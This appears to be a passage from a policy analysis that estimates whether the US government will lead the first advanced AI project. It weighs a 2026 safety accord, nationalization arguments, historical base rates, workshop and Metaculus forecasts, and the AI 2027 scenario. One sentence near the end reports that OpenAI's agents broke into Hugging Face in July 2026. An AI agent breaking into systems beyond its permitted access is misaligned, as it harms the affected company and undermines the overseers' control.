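Trump's own statements suggest he does not want the government to control AI development. In September 2026 he said the fear that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence was a hoax, and he announced an "AI Force". CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown* quotes him promising that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He said the existing courts could deal with wrongdoing.

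Later that month he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of protection that the companies accepted:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
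- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. So Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, made no commitments under the accord.

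CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December each of the six companies agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated the dates, so the administration evidently regards AI as a security matter, despite Trump's remarks about hoaxes.

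An auditor who found a dangerous model would report to the company's board, and the board would decide whether to stop the training. Closer contact between officials and the companies could still shorten the delay before a takeover. The accord mentions that its measures might one day become law, and such a law could also add a power to halt training.

### Scoring the actions

| Action | Power to start and stop development | Right to the finished model |
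|---|---|---|
| AGI programme that the commission proposed (2024) | Possible under a suitable contract | Yes |
| Genesis-Science-1 (2026) | None published | Yes, through open weights |
| Contracts for commercial models | No | Usually only a right to use it |
| Defense Production Act threat against Anthropic | No | Perhaps, on the military's terms |
| Supply-chain designation | No | No |
| August 2026 review framework | Unknown, because the text is private | Access for review |
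| White House accord (2026) | No | No |

Only the programme that Congress never funded could have met both conditions. The government has been much more interested in getting finished models than in deciding when companies train them. That makes some sense for a customer, since an army that wants to translate documents or plan supplies needs a model that works and has no particular reason to care when its training began.

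A future military contract could still give the Pentagon its own copy of a company's next model, and a new safety law could let officials halt dangerous training runs. If both powers applied before the model's training began, the project would count as government-led, even though the company would keep its staff, customers and shareholders and few people would call it nationalized. The first government-led AGI project might therefore result from ordinary purchasing and safety rules, without anyone proposing a national program like the Manhattan Project.

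### The debate over nationalization

Soon after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better for AGI to be a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. His support for the idea is more surprising than his doubt that it will happen, because he runs one of the companies that would lose their independence.

Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, thought nationalization more likely. In March 2026 he warned technology companies that they would bring it on themselves if they both took away office workers' jobs and refused to help the military. Karp had an interest in making the danger sound serious, because he was trying to persuade other companies to cooperate and Palantir sells software to the armed forces. But a takeover could become popular for the reasons he gave, even with voters who have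 never heard of AIR-10.

People who favour public ownership usually argue first that if AGI could replace much human work and decide wars, elected officials should control it, because voters can remove them but not a chief executive. A public owner would not lose customers by delaying a risky model, and merging the American laboratories would end the race between them. But a government project might hurry as much as any company if its goal were to stay ahead of China, which was largely why Aschenbrenner wanted one.

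The main argument against nationalization is that a government already has an army, a police force and the power to tax, and very little would restrain it if it also controlled AGI. Both sides can use the Anthropic dispute. Opponents can point to the value of a supplier that can refuse to help with mass surveillance and take the government to court, neither of which a laboratory inside the Pentagon could do. Supporters can object that a private executive was trying to set limits on what an elected government's armed forces may do. Anyone who trusts the courts and Congress to restrain the military will find the supporters' argument more convincing.

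Others do not think AI is dangerous enough to justify such a step. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, told CBS News that fears about AI's threat to humanity were overblown and that development should continue. If the administration kept this view, it would have little reason to take over the companies unless it feared losing to China.

The government can also own part of a company without taking it over. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of Intel, the American chipmaker, in return for subsidies and other funds that Congress had already provided, and it took no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI company would give taxpayers a share of the profits, but it would be too small to turn the company into a government laboratory.

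A full takeover would be expensive. The US constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes, and in February 2026 investors valued Anthropic alone at $380 billion. That is about 75 times what federal agencies have committed to Genesis. Taking only a copy of a finished model might cost less, but it would not meet the two-part standard.

The president probably could not nationalize an AI company without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and the companies got their mills back. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The act still allows the president to make companies fill government orders first, but not to take ownership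 of them. Congress would therefore probably have to vote for both the power to nationalize an AI company and the money to pay for it. It has been unwilling to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion, but in a crisis it might act within weeks, as it did with Covid spending in 2020.

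## Base rates from past technologies and forecasts for AGI

Forecasters usually start from a longer record than Washington's behaviour since 2024, which covers one government over less than three years. They count how many of a set of past technologies the US government developed, use that share as a base rate, and adjust it for how AI differs. For AGI, the results range from 19 to 78 percent, depending on which technologies are in the set. Direct forecasts about AGI also differ widely.

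### Counting 27.5 innovations

Bill Anderson-Samways collected past innovations that resemble AGI in some way. Some were general-purpose technologies, some were ambitious goals that a scientific field was openly pursuing, and others had both peaceful and military uses. The cases date from 1886 to 2023 and include the computer and the first synthetic virus. Anderson-Samways later wrote *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* with Oscar Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

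In a tally based on these cases, the US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28 percent. The government counts as controlling an innovation if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. The totals are fractional mainly because several parties shared control of some technologies.

| Innovations | Number | Under US government control | Share |
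|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costing at least $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

These differences rest on very few cases, though they look meaningful for AGI, which is expensive and is being developed while relations with China are tense. Even if the 27.5 cases were a random sample of comparable innovations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 15 to 47 percent. The gap between war and peace is 15 percentage points in the data, but the true gap could be anywhere from 48 points in the same direction to 17 points in the other. Most of the war years also fall in the middle of the twentieth century, when the government paid for a much larger share of American research than it does now, so war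 may explain less of the gap than it seems to.

The share for costly projects is based on three cases out of eight. If one had gone the other way, the share would be 25 percent, almost the same as for cheap projects. ARPANET cost around $675 million in today's terms, which fell short of the billion-dollar threshold. Counting it as a costly project under full government control would give 44 percent for costly projects and 20 percent for the rest.

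Giving the costly cases three times as much weight raises the overall base rate only from 28 to 31 percent. Disagreements about individual cases matter more. The airplane counts as zero for government control because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, which had backed a competitor, Samuel Langley, through the War Department. A critic objected that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. The critic also objected to counting the decoding of the human genome as zero, although the US government started and directed the Human Genome Project and paid for most of it. Counting both as government-controlled would raise the base rate to 35 percent.

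The judgement on the genome looks mistaken, or at least harsh. The airplane is harder to settle, because people can reasonably disagree about which stage of a technology counts as its invention. If the first working example counts, the Wrights invented the airplane, and a few academics invented AI in the 1940s and 1950s when they designed the first artificial neural networks. If invention means the point when a technology starts to matter in war or the economy, governments get more credit for aircraft, and who will invent AGI is still an open question. Nobody knows yet whether the decisive step towards AGI will be a new idea, a very large training run or a clever combination of existing methods.

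Government employees completed 6.04 of the 27.5 innovations, or 22 percent. Contractors completed another 1.67, which is 6 percent of all the innovations and 22 percent of the 7.7 that the government controlled. The tally probably understates the importance of contractors, because it counts everyone on the Manhattan Project as a government employee, including the staff of companies like DuPont.

### Five sets of technologies with five different answers

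In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney applied the two-part standard for a government-led project to their new set of 35 American innovations, sorted into five classes. They used lists and databases that other researchers had published, which left them less room to pick cases that suited them.

| Class | Government-led | Why AGI might belong to it |
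|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | AGI would affect most industries |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | AGI is difficult, and the payoff is uncertain |
| Technologies with peaceful and harmful uses | 57% | AGI would have many of both |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US economic output | 78% | Training and running AGI may be extremely expensive |
| Important past AI systems | 23% | AGI may come from the same kinds of organization |

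These classes are small too. The percentages could come from counts as small as 2 out of 5 for general-purpose technologies and 3 out of 13 for AI systems. If there are only five general-purpose technologies, counting one more of them as government-led would raise that figure from 40 to 60 percent.

Three of the classes are also in the earlier tally, but their shares are much higher than its 28 percent base rate. One reason is that the two researchers excluded technologies that did not originate purely in the United States. They left out nanotechnology, the Standard Model of particle physics, the Human Genome Project and research that extended the range of animals a flu virus could infect, all of which appear in some form in the earlier tally. If all four counted as zero there, removing them would raise its base rate to 33 percent.

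Leaving out foreign innovations makes sense for a question about the US government, but it excludes a lot of private invention. It removed electricity, the railway and the automobile from the list of general-purpose technologies, all mostly developed by companies and individual inventors. If the question is whether any government in the world will be first, the government share for that class should probably be lower than 40 percent.

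Anderson-Samways and Delaney also made an online tool that combines the classes. It uses a linear regression, which in simplified form is

*p* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + *b*₄*x*₄ + *b*₅*x*₅,

where *p* is the chance that the project is government-led, *a* is a starting level and each *b* is the estimated effect of belonging to one class. The user chooses each *x*, according to how relevant that class is to AIR-10, the AI that speeds up algorithmic research tenfold. With every *x* set to 1, the tool gives 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent.

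The simple average of the five percentages is 52. The tool gives a different figure because it predicts the outcome for a technology that belongs to all five classes at once. The data contain no such technology, since no past AI system cost close to 0.1 percent of US output (about $30 billion today). The tool therefore extrapolates well beyond its cases, and its wide interval is appropriate.

Giving the classes equal weight is also a choice, and a strange one if some fit AGI much better than others. Putting three-quarters of the weight on past AI systems and the rest on megaprojects gives 37 percent by simple averaging. Reversing the weights gives 64 percent, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two.

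The megaprojects probably deserve less weight than their cost suggests. Governments led most of them largely because no company could pay for them or hope to profit from them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now expect to invest, in a single year, over twenty times the threshold for a megaproject. AGI could cost as much as Apollo without needing a government to pay for it, as Apollo did. We can learn a lot from the class of past AI systems about who builds AI in ordinary times, but very little about what a frightened government would do.

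### How the workshop reached 34 percent

In 2025 the institute tried to improve on these numbers by asking people who knew about AI, the US government or forecasting. It listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 came to a three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy with experience in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

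The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants first wrote down their own forecasts and reasons. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at the data on the 35 innovations and discussed their disagreements before making a final forecast. IDEA derives from the Delphi method, which pushes a group towards consensus, but it lets participants go on disagreeing, and the organizers average their final forecasts.

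On average, participants gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10. The experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and these ranges averaged 11 to 61 percent.

The gap between experts and forecasters may mean little. With only five experts, one of them changing a forecast from 80 to 20 percent would lower the experts' average by 12 points, the whole difference between the groups. Skilled forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the following year, but there is little evidence about how either group does over a decade. The experts knew more about how Washington works, but people who choose to work on government AI policy may be more inclined to expect the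 government to act.

Participants also divided their 34 percent among the five possible forms of a government-led project.

| Form | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies might work together badly |
| Private contractor | 9% | The company would get money and perhaps legal protection | Congress would have to approve the funding |
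| Government laboratory | 4% | The state could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Public laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
| Nationalization | 4% | A sudden disaster could force quick action | Officials are likelier to step in once they have seen a finished model |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A military rival might make a sudden advance | Companies are already trying to build AIR-10 |

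The consortium came out ahead partly because it was defined broadly. One participant also thought a consortium might need coordination rather than much public money. Another cited OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first and to start helping it.

If a government-led project succeeded, participants thought there was a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Combined with the 34 percent chance that a government-led project would succeed, that is about a 16 percent chance of a successful military or intelligence project. Among the 35 innovations, military and intelligence agencies led 77 percent of the government-led projects, using a simple average of the classes, but the organizers did not calculate this figure in time to show it to anyone. Participants who expected civilian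 control mentioned the Energy Department's supercomputers and the many foreign researchers whom a military project might have to exclude.

Four participants expected the government to support private companies rather than replace them, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before the government could act. Three thought the government would be more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it, which would not count. The main reason given for expecting the government to build one was national security, especially the fear that China was catching up.

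### Did the discussion change anyone's mind?

Participants' first forecasts predicted their final ones with an *R*² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. This shows that people kept roughly the same positions relative to one another, but not that their forecasts changed little, because *R*² would be 1 even if all eleven had added ten points. The changes were also small, though. People did not become more certain, since their ranges averaged about 49 points wide at the start and 50 at the end.

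Eight of the eleven said they had raised their forecasts because of the data on past innovations. Among those who named the class that persuaded them, three named megaprojects, two named technologies with harmful uses and one named ambitious science. Nobody is on record as citing past AI systems, the class with the lowest share, partly because people were explaining why they had raised their forecasts.

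The 34 percent is not independent of the base rates, so the two cannot count as separate pieces of evidence. Some of the increase also came from the megaprojects, which are a doubtful comparison. The group as a whole still stayed far below the tool's 59 percent. Most participants evidently thought the AI industry of 2025 was a better guide than history.

The forecast also has a condition attached. Participants had to imagine that AIR-10 was first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counts as American if Americans or American companies make the main decisions, or if an American entity owns the result, even when the data centre is abroad. The 34 percent therefore leaves out worlds where China gets there first or nobody does by 2035. To get the unconditional chance that the US government is first by then, one has to multiply. For someone who thinks there is a 70 percent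 chance of AIR-10 arriving first in the United States by 2035, it is

0.70 × 0.34 ≈ 0.24, or 24 percent.

Timing also matters within the condition. In a hypothetical example, a participant gives the government a 10 percent chance if AIR-10 comes before 2029 and a 45 percent chance if it comes later. An overall forecast of 34 percent would imply that the participant puts the probability of an early arrival at a little under a third. If the participant later raised that probability to 60 percent, the forecast would fall to 24 percent without any change of opinion about the government. Four participants made this kind of argument.

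### Why the Metaculus forecasts are lower

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, gave a government project a 13 percent chance of developing the first "transformative AI" when Anderson-Samways and Delaney wrote their study. By July 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) was 15 percent for a government and 76 percent for a for-profit group.

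Metaculus has a separate question about AGI, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021). In early 2025, the forecast probability that a government project would develop the first AGI was 10 percent. The newest available figure, from after mid-May 2026, is 11 percent, compared with 87 percent for a for-profit corporation.

The Metaculus forecasters seem to be more sceptical about governments than the workshop's participants were. Their numbers are less than half as high, even though several differences between the questions should make them higher. The Metaculus questions cover every government in the world, and "part of a government project" sounds easier to satisfy than the two-part standard. They also have no 2035 cut-off. In November 2025 the median date on Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was February 2039, which would give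 governments more time to act.

That scepticism comes from only about 97 people who had forecast on the AGI question in 2026, seven more than in early 2025. By comparison, around 1,900 had forecast when the first general AI system would appear. People have little reason to update a forecast that may not resolve for decades, so the estimate could have stayed at 10 or 11 percent as much from neglect as from settled judgement.

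Metaculus users also expect the government to try to build AGI. The median answer to *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was 22 November 2027 in October 2025 and 19 February 2028 in the 2026 figures. The median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, almost three years later. These forecasts are consistent only if people expect such a project to lose the race, or to direct and pay companies without making the developer part of the government. The gap could also be an accident of different people answering different questions.

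### Two predictions about Washington in 2027

Aschenbrenner made a much bolder prediction in *Situational Awareness*, that there would be a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He gave no probability, but called the project inevitable. He expected officials in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and begin to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

His forecast is hard to prove wrong. A merger of the leading laboratories or trillions of dollars from Congress would be easy to see, but he also allowed for a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. A large defence contract for AI could satisfy that loosest reading even if the company remained in charge of its own training runs.

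By the stricter reading, little had happened by the middle of 2026. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that as of 21 May there had been no merger, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks the prediction as open because the deadline has not passed.

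The scorecard's one clear failure was Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models would fall behind as American companies guarded their secrets. Chinese open models stayed within about three to six months of the leaders. If rivals can catch up that quickly, locking down American laboratories would give the government less time than he assumed, which weakens the case for taking them over. A reader of the scorecard objected that a lead of a few months could still drive an arms race. Aschenbrenner would presumably agree, since he thought a lead of months might decide a war.

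*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It draws on trends, war games and comments from more than 100 people. The story is a best guess about one path, so some of its details are likely to be wrong even if the general picture is right.

In the story, the Pentagon starts giving OpenBrain more contracts in late 2026. In February 2027 officials discuss nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he decides to wait. China then steals the company's best model. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the Pentagon later requires security clearances for people who work on the models.

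In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI speeds up algorithmic research tenfold in June 2027. This is essentially AIR-10, and a private company reaches it first. Officials can see what is happening and could probably stop it, but the scenario mentions no formal power to decide when training starts or stops. In August the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to seize weaker companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. According to AI 2027's *Summary*, the United States does combine its leading AI projects in one of the two endings, but this happens months after AIR-10 is reached.

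*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a government that gets heavily involved but still comes second on the workshop's test. This is compatible with both Aschenbrenner's prediction and a low forecast for a government-led AIR-10. People who cite *AI 2027* as evidence that the state will build AGI are confusing heavy government involvement with the government building AGI itself.

### What can be checked by December 2026

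| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: China starts to merge its AI research under state control in mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon gives the leading company more contracts in late 2026 | It has agreements with several companies but has shut out Anthropic |
| Metaculus: a one-in-four chance of a Manhattan-style AGI project by 10 July 2026 | None announced |
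| Aschenbrenner: a sombre mood in Washington in 2026 or 2027 | Mixed, with a year left |
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | None known, with up to two years left |
| Workshop and Metaculus: who develops AIR-10 or AGI first | Cannot be checked until someone does |

The prediction about China is the clearest miss so far. In *AI 2027*, China's leader begins to nationalize AI research in the middle of 2026 and builds a giant data centre beside a nuclear power station. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by members of the same team, concedes that people would probably have heard by now if this had happened. The travel rules for Chinese researchers are only a small step towards nationalization.

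The technical predictions have done better. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the story's pace, and the later update put it at roughly 70 to 90 percent. The story reaches AIR-10 26 months after its publication in April 2025. At 70 to 90 percent of that pace, AIR-10 would arrive between about September 2027 and May 2028. This projection is crude because the graders were judging their own work and progress may speed up or stall. But even if AIR-10 came several years after those dates, it would still arrive well before the workshop's limit of 2035.

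In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo also moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The term means AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Since the middle of the year, the team has assumed in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so the dates leave out any delay that governments might impose. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who studied the team's models before publication, had expected slower progress, partly because they expected governments to intervene. One of them wrote a year later that many of the story's predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

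### How events since the workshop should change its estimate

Shorter timelines are the main reason to lower the 34 percent. Participants already worried that AIR-10 would come before the government was ready, and since then AI has moved quickly while the government has started no project that would qualify. Suppose that, in the worlds where a government-led project eventually wins, it would have begun in public by now a quarter of the time. The absence of one then multiplies the odds by three-quarters:

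(0.34 / 0.66) × 0.75 ≈ 0.39,

which is a probability of about 28 percent. A secret project would weaken this inference, though it would need so many chips and researchers that it could not stay small.

The events of July 2026 are more informative than the passing of time, and they are a reason to cut the 4 percent for nationalization. One participant had suggested that a sudden disaster might lead to it. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, the government responded with a voluntary review framework and left development in private hands. A worse incident could still produce a stronger reaction.

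The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, however, makes legal compulsion look less remote than it did in 2025, when three participants said the political climate did not support it. But the threat concerned the use of a finished model, and the government did not carry it out. Officials also have closer contact with the companies than they did then, so if they became frightened, they would find out sooner what was going on. That probably raises the chance of a late takeover or a contract that gives the government real powers.

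A consortium accounted for the largest part of the forecast, but nothing has made one more likely. The leading companies have signed the same safety accord but compete as hard as before. Growth in private spending has strengthened the argument that a consortium would need little public money, but the companies have less reason to accept one while they can finance themselves.

Together, these changes justify lowering the estimate to around 25 percent, on the workshop's condition. The reduction should not be much larger, because the workshop's participants never expected the government to move quickly and most of the years before 2035 remain. It should be smaller for AGI in the broad sense, since a government that missed AIR-10 might still have time to take over before a company finished the rest.

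Even the arrival of AIR-10 would provide little evidence about who forecast better. The workshop put the probability that a company would be first at 66 percent, and Metaculus put it at about 89 percent, so that outcome would favour Metaculus by only 1.35 to 1. If the government is first, the result would favour the workshop by about 3 to 1. Both comparisons are rough because the questions differ.
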